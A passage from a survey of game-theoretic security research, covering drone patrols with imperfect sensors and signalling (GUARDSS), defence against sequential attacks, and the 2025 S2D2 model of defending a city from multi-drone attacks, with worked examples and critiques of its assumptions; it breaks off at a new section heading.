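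If the drones detect every attacker, the patroller should always check the outer site without a drone, and the defender loses nothing. If the drones miss 80 per cent of attackers and the defender keeps this plan, the attacker goes to a site with a drone and succeeds four times in five, so the defender's expected loss is 4. Without drones, the patroller could check one outer site at random, and the expected loss would be 3.33. A plan that allows for the drones' errors reduces the expected loss to 2.86 by having the patroller check each site with a drone two times in seven and the site without one three times in seven.

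This routine check is the main addition in the full version of the model, which Bondi, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *To Signal or Not To Signal*, published the following year. Every patroller has an assigned adjacent site to visit if no alarm comes. A site can now be in six states, with reach limited to adjacent sites:

| At the site | Patroller in reach? | Due to check the site? | Does an attack fail? |
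|---|---|---|---|
| Patroller | – | – | Yes |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | Either | No | No |
| Sensor | No | No | No |
| Sensor | Yes | No | Only if the sensor detects it |
| Sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After the attacker arrives, a drone at the site either detects him or misses him, and then shows a warning light or stays dark. The patrollers then move to the site of a detection if one is within reach, and otherwise to their assigned sites. The attacker then reads the signal, perhaps wrongly, and decides whether to go on. He may overlook a warning or the whole drone, but he never sees a warning that isn't there. An attacker who knows that he often overlooks warnings may become cautious and leave even when the drone looks dark.

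The defender keeps one advantage whatever the error rate, because she knows whether her drone has detected the attacker and he does not. If drones lit up only after a detection, an attacker who saw a dark drone would know that he had escaped notice. Under the best plans, drones therefore sometimes light up when they have detected nothing.

Bondi and colleagues leave out false alarms because a ranger can look at the video and dismiss them. That simplification is reasonable for a park, but less so for a city, where defenders have only seconds to respond and many harmless drones are in the air. Some 2026 models include misidentified drones.

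### The GUARDSS algorithm

The algorithm for this game is GUARDSS, short for Games with Uncertainty And Response to Detection with Signaling Solver. It follows the method from the airport work, solving one linear program for each site the attacker might choose. These programs are hard to solve because there are so many possible deployments. With six states per site, ten sites give up to 60 million combinations, though many of these would need more patrollers or drones than the defender has.

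GUARDSS starts with a few deployments and adds better ones, as the algorithm of Xu and colleagues does. It also quickly computes an upper limit on what each linear program could achieve and skips the programs that cannot beat the best result so far. Listing every deployment took more than an hour for all the test games with 16 sites. GUARDSS could handle 80 sites in that time, and when it started from a well-chosen set of deployments, it also solved 13 of 40 games with 90 or 100 sites.

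Bondi and colleagues prove that the defender's best payoff never rises when her sensors miss attackers more often. A defender with better sensors could always imitate one with worse sensors by ignoring some of her detections, so better sensors can't leave her worse off. They also construct games in which the defender's loss from ignoring the chance that attackers misread her signals can be arbitrarily large, because attackers who overlook the warnings go ahead with attacks that she expected to deter.

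### The cost of ignoring errors

Bondi and colleagues measured the loss from ignoring errors by comparing GUARDSS with a plan that assumed none, on randomly generated networks of ten sites with one patroller and three drones. They raised either the rate of missed detections or the rate of misread signals from 0 to 0.9. The percentages in the table are on a normalised scale.

| Result | Plan allows for errors | Plan assumes no errors |
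|---|---|---|
| Fall in the defender's payoff as missed detections rise | 12% | 210% |
| Fall in the defender's payoff as misread signals rise | 1% | 18% |
| Chance of a sensor at the site the attacker chooses | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Chance that this site has a sensor and a patroller in reach who is not due to check it | 0.04 | 0.43 |

Most of the difference comes from the last two rows. A planner who trusts the sensors sends the patrollers' routine checks elsewhere, so the sites with sensors become the weak points and the attacker goes there. A rough estimate of the miss rate is usually enough to avoid this. When the estimate was wrong by 0.1 or 0.2, the defender's payoff typically changed by no more than 5 or 6 per cent.

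Drones that miss too many attackers can be less useful than an extra patroller. On networks of 15 sites, three patrollers with two or three drones did better than four patrollers when the drones missed 30 per cent of attackers, but four patrollers did better when the drones missed 80 per cent.

The other test used a map of likely poaching sites in a South African park, with links between sites less than 5 kilometres apart. The researchers had been working there with Air Shepherd, an organisation that flies conservation drones, and had already deployed a drone with automatic detection. GUARDSS ran only in simulation, with three drones, one patroller and a miss rate of 0.3. It did better than random placement, having no drones, and a plan that assumed perfect detection. That last plan did worse than having no drones, even though the drones detected 70 per cent of poachers. *Protecting Animals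 From Poaching* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar simulation with a miss rate of 0.7, in which drones helped only slightly even when the plan allowed for their errors.

Like ARMOR's gain over uniform random patrols, these gains are calculated within the model. The random games also assume that the defender loses more from a successful attack than she gains from catching a poacher. The stated reason is that a live animal is worth more to tourism than a dead one is to a poacher. These games are far from zero-sum, which favours signalling.

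GUARDSS is also limited to a single attacker and to patrollers who make one move instead of following a route. *Reinforcement Learning for Unified Allocation and Patrolling in Signaling Games with Uncertainty* (Venugopal, Bondi and colleagues, 2020) lets drones, rangers and up to two attackers move step by step over a grid, and trains the defenders by trial and error in simulation. On a grid of 225 cells with one attacker and realistic animal numbers, the defender's average payoff was −5.5, against −14.1 when the team started from positions GUARDSS had chosen. Training took about 10 minutes, while GUARDSS took about 80. The comparison favours the newer method, because GUARDSS was designed for a different game and the test used none of its signalling. *Evolutionary Approach to Security Games with Signaling* (Żychowski, Mańdziuk and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that repeatedly combines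 and alters candidate plans and keeps the better ones. It beat earlier methods on most of 342 instances of the kind of game GUARDSS solves.

The trained drones in the grid game also learned to use warnings much as the theory recommends, without being programmed to. When the rangers were too far away to catch an attacker, the drones turned on their lights and made him flee. When the drones had seen nobody for a long time, they often began signalling anyway, perhaps to make up for attackers they had missed.

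## 2018 to 2020: Attackers who strike more than once

When a ranger answers a drone's report, she leaves the rest of the park unguarded. This does no harm in a game with one attack, because the game ends when she arrives. If the attacker can strike again, he may hit a low-value site first to draw her away from a valuable one.

In a *sequential attack*, one attacker can strike several sites in turn. Some papers use the phrase "sequential security game" more broadly. In *A Generic Metaheuristic Approach to Sequential Security Games* (2019), for example, the two sides move step by step, but the game ends as soon as the defender intercepts the attacker.

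### One patroller and several alarms

In *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, De Nittis and Gatti (2018) modelled a single patroller facing an attacker who can strike several times. Their example is the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, three of which took place within about 1,150 metres of one another.

The patroller moves one step per turn on a network of locations. An attack on a site takes a set number of turns, and she stops it if she arrives within that time. She learns at once from an alarm which site is under attack, and the alarm never fails or gives a false warning. The attacker can use his strikes together or one at a time, and he can always see where the patroller is. The game is zero-sum, and the defender loses the value of every site where an attack succeeds.

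Against a single strike, the patroller should wait at a well-chosen location and take the shortest path to the alarm. This plan can fail when the attacker can strike twice. In one example, two sites are four steps apart, and an attack on either takes four turns. If both attacks start together, a patroller standing at one site stops the attack there and reaches the other just in time. But if the attacker strikes the far site first, and then strikes the near site when she has just left it, she will be too late for one of them whether she goes on or turns back.

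Even when the defender should respond, the shortest path may be the wrong one. De Nittis and Gatti describe a network in which the first site under attack is three steps away by one route and four by another. The longer route lets her save both sites no matter when the second strike comes, but if she takes the shorter one, a second strike at the wrong moment is certain to make her lose a site.

Their algorithm for two strikes, PathFinder, looks for such routes. For each location the patroller could reach at each turn, it finds the most damaging second strike. It then picks the route on which the worst such strike does the least damage, or keeps her where she is if that is better. Repeating this for every starting location shows where she should wait. The amount of computation grows with the fifth power of the number of locations, so doubling the number of locations multiplies it by about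 32.

### A three-site example

Suppose a city has one defence drone and three sites in a line, with a power station worth 12 between a market worth 6 and a depot worth 3. The power station is one step from the market and four steps from the depot. An attack takes four turns at the depot and two at either of the other sites. The drone waits at the power station, from which it can reach any one site in time.

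The attacker strikes the depot first. The drone needs all four turns to get there, so it cannot wait to see whether another strike follows. Once it is three steps from the power station, it can no longer return within two turns, and the attacker can strike again. The table shows the city's total loss.

| Drone's reply to the first strike | No second strike | Second strike on the market | Second strike on the power station |
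|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the depot at once | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Stays at the power station | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best response to an attack on the depot depends on whether the attacker can strike again, which the city may not know. If he has two strikes, the drone should stay where it is and leave the depot undefended. If he has only one, staying adds 3 to the city's loss with no benefit. When the city is unsure, sending the drone to the depot has the lower expected loss only if the chance of a second strike is below one quarter.

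### Guessing how many strikes remain

De Nittis and Gatti measured how much a defender loses by guessing the number of strikes wrongly. They divided what she saves by what she would have saved had she known the number. In the worst case, a guess that is off by one brings this ratio arbitrarily close to zero.

The worst case for underestimating the number of strikes resembles the example above. A defender who expects only one strike leaves a valuable site to protect a distant, almost worthless one, and the second strike destroys the valuable site. Overestimating the number can be just as bad. Suppose the defender can save only one of several sites, and one is worth slightly more than the rest. If she expects another strike, she may not respond to the current one in case the next hits the most valuable site, and she saves nothing if no other strike comes.

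A ratio can make a small loss look severe if there was little to save, so they also measured the difference. If no site is worth more than 1, a defender who guesses two strikes too few can lose about 2 more than with a correct guess. Guessing too high can cause as much extra loss, but never more than the attacker's actual number of strikes.

The defender could instead avoid guessing and use an *online* rule, a fixed rule for answering each alarm as it comes. Such a rule is *competitive* if it always secures at least some set fraction of what a defender who knew the strikes in advance would get. De Nittis and Gatti proved that against *k* strikes, no deterministic online rule can guarantee a fraction better than 1/(*k* − 1). This limit falls towards zero as *k* grows, so no deterministic online rule can guarantee a set fraction for every number of strikes.

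The proof uses one distant site and several that are close together. With five strikes, the attacker hits the distant site first and then the four that are close together. A defender with foresight ignores the first alarm and saves all four, while one who answers it saves only one site, a quarter as many. But a defender who always ignored the distant alarm would save nothing if no other strike followed.

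De Nittis and Gatti found that choosing at random helps. Their rule answers each alarm with probability one half and otherwise stays put. Against five strikes, it secured about half of what a defender who knew the strikes in advance would secure, compared with a quarter for the best fixed rule. Against ten, the fractions fell to 0.22 and 0.11, and by 100 strikes the advantage had almost gone. The two calculated these results only for the type of map on which fixed rules do badly.

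The city with the power station can use the same idea. If the drone always goes to the depot, the city may lose 9 more than it would have with foresight, and if the drone always stays, the city may lose 3 more. If the drone goes one time in four, the average extra loss is 2.25 whether or not a second strike comes.

All these results assume a perfect alarm. De Nittis and Gatti left missed and false alarms to later work, but they cite an earlier single-attack model in which missed alarms can make waiting in one place a very poor plan. They also note that an attacker can use a spare attack as something like a false alarm.

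### What the attacker learns from a strike

The attacker, like the defender, can learn from the first strike. In most security games he knows only the probabilities of the defender's deployments, so his first strike gives him information about that day's deployment, whereas in the patrolling game he already knows where the patroller is.

Suppose two units guard four equally valuable sites, A, B, C and D, and do not move during the attack. On half the days they guard A and B, and on the other half C and D, so every site has a coverage probability of 0.5. The attacker has two strikes, and a unit that is present always stops an attack. If he launches both at once, he succeeds once on average, whichever sites he picks. If he strikes A first, he learns which pair is guarded. He can then strike B if the first attack succeeded, or C or D if it failed. His second strike always succeeds, so his average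 rises to 1.5.

The defender can avoid this by choosing the two guarded sites at random from all six pairs. The coverage probabilities are still 0.5, but the attacker's average falls back to 1 even if he strikes the sites one after another. In Korzhyk and colleagues' model of simultaneous attacks, the two schedules would be equally good because only the coverage probabilities matter. Against a sequential attack, the defender must also consider which sites are guarded on the same days, so the shortcut that made the earlier games easy to solve is no longer enough.

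*Tackling Sequential Attacks in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2019) presents a Stackelberg game in which a single attacker strikes several sites in turn. Both sides observe events as they happen and plan ahead, and the defender's units either stay where they are or move freely between strikes. The paper shows that the attacker does better by striking in sequence, so a defender who plans for only one strike underestimates the threat. It also gives compact ways to describe the history of the game and the two sides' strategies. When units can move, however, its method works for only two strikes. *Using One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games for Solving Zero-Sum Security Games* (Tomášek, Bošanský and Nguyen, 2020) aims to remove that limit.

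### Several rounds with hidden defenders

Tomášek and colleagues model a zero-sum game with a set number of rounds. In each round, the defender may move her units, with a fixed penalty per move, and the attacker picks one site. Both then learn whether a unit was protecting it. The site drops out of the game whatever the result, and so does any unit that was protecting it, because that unit is busy with the attack.

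The defender knows where all her units are and is uncertain only about the next strike. The attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy, which sites remain and how many units she has left, but not where those units are. He has to estimate the probability of each possible placement from her strategy and the results so far. Game theorists call such a game *one-sided partially observable*, and there are algorithms for solving these games over many rounds.

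The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the game's value for each set of beliefs the attacker might hold. It simulates possible rounds to narrow the gap where this matters most, and stops when the gap is small enough. Like the linear programs of 2010, it records the chance that each unit is at each site, because a single coverage probability per site would not show which unit to remove after a failed attack.

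Each round still requires solving a linear program, whose size in the exact version depends on the number of combined moves the units could make. With *T* sites and *R* units, there are up to *T* to the power 2*R* of these, since each unit has a starting site and a destination. Tomášek and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler version in which each unit has its own list of sites and no two lists overlap. The units' moves can then be treated separately, which reduces the number of possible moves to *T*² times *R*.

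| Sites | Units | Combined moves, exact version | Moves when each unit has its own sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 10 | 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 |

Giving each unit its own list of sites can weaken the defence. With two units and three sites worth 3 each, the exact version covers every site with probability two thirds, so the attacker's expected gain is 1. If one unit is assigned two sites and the other unit the third, the third site is always covered but the other two are each covered only half the time. The attacker's expected gain is then 1.5.

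In Tomášek and colleagues' tests on random games, this disadvantage shrank as the games grew. As a share of the initial gap between the high and low estimates, it fell from an average of 0.37 with four sites to 0.20 with ten. Solving each round as a separate game was much faster, but its plans became much worse than the exact ones as games grew, because they ignored how one round's deployment affects the next.

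The exact version solved nearly all games with up to ten sites within two hours each when there were few units and strikes. When the researchers added units, it solved only the games with two, and in their tests of longer attacks it solved none. The simpler version finished all the games in both tests. For games too large for the exact version, the researchers checked how much an attacker could gain by choosing the best reply to the simpler version's plan. On average, the attacker's gain exceeded the algorithm's upper estimate by less than 5 per cent of the initial gap.

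The two games leave out different parts of a city's problem. De Nittis and Gatti include distance and travel time but have only one patroller, whom the attacker can always see. Tomášek and colleagues allow several hidden units, but a unit can reach any site before the next strike, regardless of distance. Under their rules, the diversion in the three-site example would fail unless the first strike caught the drone at the depot and kept it there. Otherwise, the drone could go to the depot and return to the power station in time.

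### The number of possible plans

A plan for a sequential attack has to cover each result the attacker might see. With three strikes, he needs a first site, a second site for success and another for failure, and a third site for each of the four results that could follow. On a map of 100 sites where he never strikes the same one twice, the number of plans grows like this:

| Strikes | Possible attack plans |
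|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 980,100 |
| 3 | About 90 trillion |
| 4 | About 7 × 10²⁹ |

These counts leave out timing and travel. In the patrolling game, the attacker can wait as long as he likes before striking, so the tree of possible games is infinite. De Nittis and Gatti proved that an attacker with two strikes does best to make the second while the patroller is on her way to the first, which makes the tree finite. With more strikes, their method has to solve a separate problem for each combination of sites that might be under attack. Their bound on the number of problems is roughly the number of locations to the power *k*², where *k* is the number of strikes. For 100 locations and three strikes, that is 10¹⁸. Even when all the strikes land together, deciding whether one patroller can reach every attacked site in time is NP-hard in the number of strikes.

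The defender's options multiply too, because she can redeploy after every strike. Tan (2022), in *Double-Oracle Deep Reinforcement Learning for Handling Exponential Action Space*, notes that they grow exponentially with the number of time steps. Tan's method is a double oracle, like the one for road networks, but it trains neural networks to find approximate best replies instead of computing them exactly. In larger games it did better than the other methods Tan tested, but because its best replies are approximate, a cleverer attacker might still do better.

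None of these methods could yet handle a city with hundreds of locations, several defence drones and several attackers. Mutzari and colleagues call the attacker's strategy space "overwhelmingly large". In S2D2, they made it finite by limiting each attack drone's payload and battery, then divided the city into neighbourhoods small enough to solve.

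## 2025: The S2D2 model of a multi-drone attack on a city

In December 2025, Mutzari and colleagues published a game in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that combines features found only separately in the models of 2018 to 2020. It has several attack drones, each able to strike more than once, and several defence drones that take time to move between places.

### The rules

S2D2 represents the city as a network of locations, with links between adjacent ones. If the attacker destroys a location, the attacker gains that location's reward and the city suffers its penalty, which may differ in size from the reward. The attacker has *A* drones and the city has *D*. In each time step, a drone uses one unit of battery to either fly to an adjacent location or hover where it is.

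An attack drone has a payload of *P* strikes and a battery of *B* steps. It can destroy a location only once, and it can skip locations on its way to better ones. A defence drone destroys any attack drone it meets at a location. Defence drones have the same battery, so the game lasts at most *B* steps.

Under these rules, a defence drone survives an interception and can go after another intruder, unlike the one-way Coyote. An attack drone can begin its flight at any location, so the game starts with the drones already over the city and leaves out their approach. Drones meet only at locations, so the rules, taken literally, let two drones on the same link swap places without colliding.

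In S2D2, the attacker receives no penalty for losing a drone, and the city receives no reward for destroying one. Mutzari and colleagues argue that these payoffs are unnecessary because destroying a drone already prevents its remaining strikes. But without a penalty, the attacker's payoff from an attack can never be negative, so no defence can deter him and the city can only reduce the damage.

### Who knows what

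| | The defender knows | The attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | *A*, *P* and *B* | *D* |
| Values | Every reward and penalty | Every reward |
| The other side's plan | That the attacker will choose a best response | The mixed strategy, but not the day's draw |
| Drones in flight | The position of each attack drone from its first strike onwards | Nothing, until a meeting destroys the attack drone |
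| Losses | Which locations are gone and which attack drones are down | Nothing about the fate of his other drones |

The attacker does not need to know the city's penalties because, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, a follower who knows the leader's mixed strategy can choose his best response from his own payoffs alone. If both sides moved at once, he would have to work out the city's strategy from its payoffs, which he is less likely to know.

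Because an attack drone is invisible until it strikes, the city can stop its first strike only if a defence drone happens to be there. Pursuit can prevent only later strikes, so it would be useless if every attack drone carried a single payload. Earlier work on intercepting drones mostly assumed that defenders spot an intruder before it does any damage and that the intruder then flies in a straight line. Mutzari and colleagues do not assume detection before the first strike, but they assume perfect tracking after it, which several 2026 models do not.

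The defender's knowledge of *P* is a strong assumption, and Mutzari and colleagues do not defend it at length, as they do most of their others. De Nittis and Gatti had shown that a defender who misjudges the number of remaining strikes by one can lose almost everything she might have saved. The defender in the S2D2 game cannot make this mistake, because she knows each drone's payload and sees every strike.

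### Plans and payoffs

Each attack drone's plan consists of a path through the network and at most *P* steps at which to strike. The attacker's pure strategy is one such plan for each drone, all fixed before the attack begins.

The defender's pure strategy is more complicated because her drones can react. It sets each drone's starting location and a rule for choosing each drone's next move at every later step. The rule depends only on the current positions of the defence drones, the current position of each attack drone (or its status as unseen or destroyed), and which locations have been destroyed.

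Both sides start with a payoff of zero, and each step of the game updates it as follows:

1. Every surviving drone moves.
2. The attacker's total rises by the rewards of the locations destroyed in this step, *uᵃₜ* = *uᵃₜ₋₁* + *rᵃₜ*. The defender's total changes by the penalties, which are negative numbers, *uᵈₜ* = *uᵈₜ₋₁* + *pᵈₜ*.
3. The rewards and penalties of the destroyed locations become zero, so nobody can count them twice.
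4. Attack drones that met a defence drone or used their last payload leave the game.

The totals after step *B* are the payoffs. If the defender uses a mixed strategy, each side's expected payoff is the average over her pure strategies, weighted by their probabilities. The solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, as in most earlier models.

In principle, the defender could solve one linear program for each plan the attacker might choose, as in the airport game. The limits on payload and battery make the number of plans finite but still enormous. On a street grid, a drone has five options at each step, since it can fly to one of four neighbouring crossings or hover. There are therefore 3,125 possible paths of six locations from any starting point, and 57 ways to choose at most four of a path's six steps for strikes. With 1,000 starting points, one drone has about 178 million plans,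 and four drones together have about 10³³.

An efficient exact algorithm is also unlikely to exist. If every drone has only one unit of battery, the game becomes the one in which all strikes land at once, and finding the best commitment in that game is already NP-hard. S2D2 therefore looks for an approximate solution by dividing the city into neighbourhoods.

### Two drones against two on a map of 41 locations

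Mutzari and colleagues illustrate the game on a small map. Only six of its 41 locations have any value, and each represents a gain of 1 to the attacker and a loss of 1 to the city. They form three pairs: 28 and 23, 37 and 32, and 5 and 7. Each side has two drones, and each attack drone has a payload of two and a battery of four. One attack drone can hit both targets in a pair, but the pairs are too far apart for it to reach a second pair.

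Suppose the city always starts its drones at locations 1 and 3 and sends each towards the nearest attack drone it can see. Location 1 is between targets 28 and 23, and location 3 is near targets 5 and 7. The attacker knows this and sends one drone to each of the other two pairs of targets.

| Step | First attack drone | Second attack drone | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strikes 37 | Strikes 28 | 2 |
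| 2 | Flies to 38 | Flies to 27 and meets the defence drone from 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Flies to 39 | – | 2 |
| 4 | Strikes 32 | – | 3 |

The defence drone from location 1 saves target 23, and the one from location 3 saves nothing. Any other fixed deployment has the same weakness, because two drones cannot guard three pairs and the attacker always knows which pair is unguarded.

Location 2 is in the area of targets 37 and 32. The city can use it to choose at random among three equally likely deployments. The attack is the same as before. The paper gives no totals for these deployments, but they can be calculated from the rules if a defence drone near a pair always saves the second target, as it did above.

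| Defence drones start at | Lost from 37 and 32 | Lost from 28 and 23 | City's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The city's average loss is 2.67, assuming an attack drone can make four moves. The paper's formal definition allows only four locations, which is one too few for the paper's own path from 28 to 23. Choosing another two pairs would not help the attacker, because each pair has a defence drone nearby with probability two thirds. Sending both drones to one pair would be worse for him, since they could destroy only two targets.

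The improvement from 3 to 2.67 is modest because a drone waiting between two targets cannot prevent the first strike. The city does better if its drones also choose at random where to wait. Suppose each defence drone picks one of the two targets in its area by a coin toss and stays there. An attack drone that goes to a guarded pair then meets the defender at once half the time. Otherwise it destroys one target and meets the defender at the other. On average, an attack drone destroys 0.5 targets in a guarded pair and 2 in an unguarded one. Overall, each attack drone destroys an average of 1 target, so the city's average loss falls to 2.

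### Can an attacker learn such a plan?

The S2D2 defender's strategy is harder to observe in advance than an airport's dog patrols, where a spy can count how often the dogs are in each terminal. It specifies what every drone will do in millions of situations, most of which arise only during an attack. On the 41-location map, the drones can be in about 3.1 million combinations of positions, before counting which targets are gone. Even for ordinary security games, An, Kempe and colleagues (2012), in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, had already called it "clearly simplistic" to assume that attackers know the defender's strategy perfectly, because surveillance is risky and delays the attack.

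Mutzari and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker probably could not learn the whole strategy from surveillance alone. But they argue that he can observe how the city divides its map and how often each part has a drone, and that the strategy within one neighbourhood is much simpler. He might also run the published algorithm, or get the plan from stolen software or an insider.

Their main argument for assuming a strong attacker is caution. If a city plans for a weak attacker and meets a strong one, the results could be severe. In the opposite case, they argue, the defence may be less effective than it could have been, but the damage will not exceed what the model predicts.

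This is true of zero-sum games, in which a badly informed attacker can only do worse. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) also shows that the defender loses little by ignoring the limits of the attacker's surveillance. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the loss is at most of the order of √(ln(*mdk*)/*k*), where *m* is the number of units, *d* the number of sites each can cover and *k* the number of days the attacker has watched.

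But S2D2's game is not zero-sum in general, so the argument can fail. Blum and colleagues give an example with one unit, and the same can happen with payoffs like S2D2's. Suppose a city has one drone and two sites, each worth 1 to the attacker. The city loses 1 if he destroys the first and 3 if he destroys the second. Its best commitment is to guard each site half the time. A fully informed attacker is then indifferent between the sites, and by the usual convention he strikes the first, so the model predicts an average loss of 0.5.

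Now suppose the attacker has watched for only five days and strikes the site where he has seen the drone less often. He is equally likely to choose either site, and the expected loss is 0.5 at the first and 1.5 at the second. The city's average loss is therefore 1, twice the prediction, although this attacker knows less than the model assumes.

The city could protect itself by guarding the second site more often. If it guarded that site 60 per cent of the time, it would lose 0.6 to a fully informed attacker, who would strike the first site, and about 0.79 to the attacker with five days of surveillance.

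### Why the game is not zero-sum

Mutzari and colleagues considered a zero-sum game, which would not have required assuming that the attacker knows the defence strategy. They rejected it because the attacker and the city may have different priorities. For example, the attacker may care most about damaging infrastructure while the city cares most about casualties. A zero-sum model would then predict the wrong targets, and the damage could be greater than predicted.

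In return, they accept a solution that depends on how an indifferent attacker chooses. Like most of the literature, they assume that he breaks ties in the city's favour. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call a commitment *unstable* if the follower, here the attacker, has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, her best commitment is, with probability one, either a single fixed option or an unstable mixture. In a zero-sum game, however, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium is stable.

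The theorem does not apply directly to S2D2, because it covers games in which each combination of choices has its own random payoff, whereas a security game derives its payoffs from a few numbers per site. The two-site example still has this weakness, as does the earlier four-site game from Sinha and colleagues. The usual remedy is a small change in coverage, but Bulinski and colleagues point out that a smaller mistake by the attacker is enough to undo a smaller change. Some methods have the defender plan for whichever of the attacker's nearly best responses is worst for the defender, but they do not scale to large games.

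S2D2 also requires accurate information about the attacker's motives. A city facing a known group with a record of attacks has some basis for estimating that group's rewards, but a zero-sum game remains the safer choice against an unknown attacker.

### Why the attack drones do not change course

The defence drones react to what they see (*closed-loop* control), while the attack drones follow fixed paths (*open-loop* control). Mutzari and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would probably see part of what is happening and adjust. They argue that small drones are hard to track, so neither side should know the other's positions at first. The city can track an attack drone only because the drone reveals itself by doing serious damage.

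Under those information assumptions, the fixed paths do not disadvantage the attacker. An attack drone receives no information during its flight except whether it has survived, and a destroyed drone has no decisions left to make, so the best plan for a surviving drone can be fixed in advance. The attacker is therefore limited by his blindness rather than by the fixed paths. If his drones could see defence drones at a distance or report their losses to one another, he could do better by adapting, like the attacker in the earlier example who learned from his first strike which sites were guarded.

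Mutzari and colleagues expect an attacker who can see the defence drones to do more damage, but leave that case to future work. They suggest that if the extra damage turned out to be large, the city should put more effort into keeping its drones' positions secret.

### Why use a graph for aircraft

Drones can fly over buildings, but S2D2 restricts their movement to a network of locations. Mutzari and colleagues justify this by arguing that a city is large and a drone needs time to cross it, which the links represent. Since the defenders also fly, both sides move at similar speeds. The network need not be a regular grid, so it can represent a cluster of skyscrapers or an area with GPS jamming. The same model would also suit attackers who travel by road.

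Every link takes one step to cross, regardless of its length. A planner can make a long link take more steps by adding locations of no value along it. Mutzari and colleagues list different speeds for different drones among the extensions for later work. They defend small values of *B* by citing eight months of drone tracking over The Hague, in which flights averaged 298 seconds and the longest lasted 720 seconds.

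A different model would apply if drones were so fast that any target was within one step of any other. The attacker would have *A* × *P* simultaneous strikes and the city would have *D* guards, so four drones with four payloads each would become 16 separate strikes. A fast exact method can find a Nash equilibrium of this game, but the game leaves out the main benefit of intercepting a drone, which is preventing its remaining strikes.

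*How to defend a city from drone swarm attack* (Kraus, 2024), a research proposal by one of S2D2's creators, describes two planned models. The first is a game on a graph. The second is a *differential game*, which instead models flight directly, with drones moving continuously across a plane and each side steering from moment to moment. The 2025 paper develops the graph game, without the static defence units that Kraus had also planned.

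*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, models drone defence as a differential game. The drones fly at constant speed with a limited turning rate, and the defenders are faster than the intruders. The report compares defence tactics that assume the intruders will respond as well as they can with tactics that optimise only the defenders' own movements. Against intruders that could manoeuvre, the first set raised the estimated chance of stopping all of them from 94.6 to 96.8 per cent.

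In Allen's simulation, the defenders see every drone from the start, and the intruders manoeuvre without regard to where the defenders are. The defenders therefore do not need to hide their deployment or guess where the first strike will fall, the two problems that S2D2's mixed strategy is meant to solve.

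## 2025: Keeping each drone in one neighbourhood

S2D2 puts at most one defence drone in each neighbourhood, and every drone stays in the neighbourhood where it starts. It computes the defence as if the attacker were bound by the same limits. Mutzari and colleagues call a division of the map into neighbourhoods a *coarsening*, and say that a strategy *respects* the coarsening if it keeps to these limits.

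A real attacker can break the model's rules. If several attack drones appear in one neighbourhood, the defence drone there chases one at random and ignores the others. If an attack drone leaves the neighbourhood, the defence drone halts.

### Reasons for confining the drones

The restriction mainly saves computation. On the street grid of 1,000 locations mentioned earlier, four attack drones have about 10³³ joint plans. If the map is divided into 20 neighbourhoods of 50 locations, a single attack drone has at most 8.9 million plans in each. S2D2 solves the neighbourhoods one at a time, so the plans add up to at most 178 million. The defender's problem also shrinks, from about 10²⁴ combinations of drone positions on the whole map with four drones a side to about 2,600 in a neighbourhood of 50 locations with one drone a side. Kraus had proposed dividing the city this way in 2024.

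The saving can weaken the defence. When Tomášek and colleagues gave each unit its own list of sites in 2020, the attacker's expected gain in their small example rose from 1 to 1.5. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* (2017) avoids this drawback by splitting the patrolled space into intervals in which all patrol positions are equivalent for the purposes of the problem, so treating an interval as a single position loses nothing. The locations in an S2D2 neighbourhood, however, are not equivalent, and a drone has to move among them.

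Planners of much larger drone defences also work with small groups. Douglas, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Building Large-Scale Drone Defenses from Small-Team Strategies*, simulate up to 45 defenders protecting a single target from up to 30 attackers, and every drone can see all the others. They first search for good tactics for small teams and record how often each size of team wins. Their program might then split ten attackers into groups of three, three and four, and assign a separate team to each.

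Douglas and colleagues' best teams won 95 per cent of simulated fights at three against three and 88 per cent at four against four. If ten defenders split into two teams of three and one of four, and their fights were independent, they would win all three about 79 per cent of the time. But Douglas and colleagues warn that a team that is strong alone may not stay strong when combined with others, so they test the combined defence and use the results to revise the small teams. S2D2 has no such step, and its guarantee depends on the neighbourhoods being too far apart to affect one another.

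Distance is another reason for the restriction. Defence drones are no faster than attack drones, so one that sets out for another part of the city after a strike there may arrive when the attack is over. If neighbourhoods are far enough apart, crossing between them is useless, so forbidding it does not weaken the city's defence.

The remaining reason is political. Mutzari and colleagues write that officials need "to be seen to be distributing defensive assets in a fair way", even if some places are worth more than others. A drone that belongs to one area cannot be called away to a richer one. But keeping drones in their neighbourhoods does not make the distribution equal, because S2D2 discards neighbourhoods with little of interest to the attacker, and the presence probabilities of the others can differ. S2D2's neighbourhoods also don't have to follow district boundaries, so a councillor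 could not easily check how well her district is protected.

A planner who wants fairness has to add it to the model. Bucarey and Labbé (2019), in *Discussion of Fairness and Implementability in Stackelberg Security Games*, give an invented example with five sites, two guards and three population groups. Its strong Stackelberg equilibrium gives 28 per cent of the protection to a group with 14 per cent of the people, and 29 per cent to a group with half the people.

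One remedy keeps each group's protection within a set percentage of its share of the population. The other labels each site with its largest group and limits the total coverage for each label. Stricter limits reduce the defender's expected payoff more, and the population limits reduce it more than the label limits do. A plan can also meet the population limits on average but break them on particular days. The label version avoids this by rounding its limits to whole numbers of guards, which makes them loose. In the five-site example, with a tolerance of 25 per cent, each label may receive anything from no guards to one.

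### The four conditions

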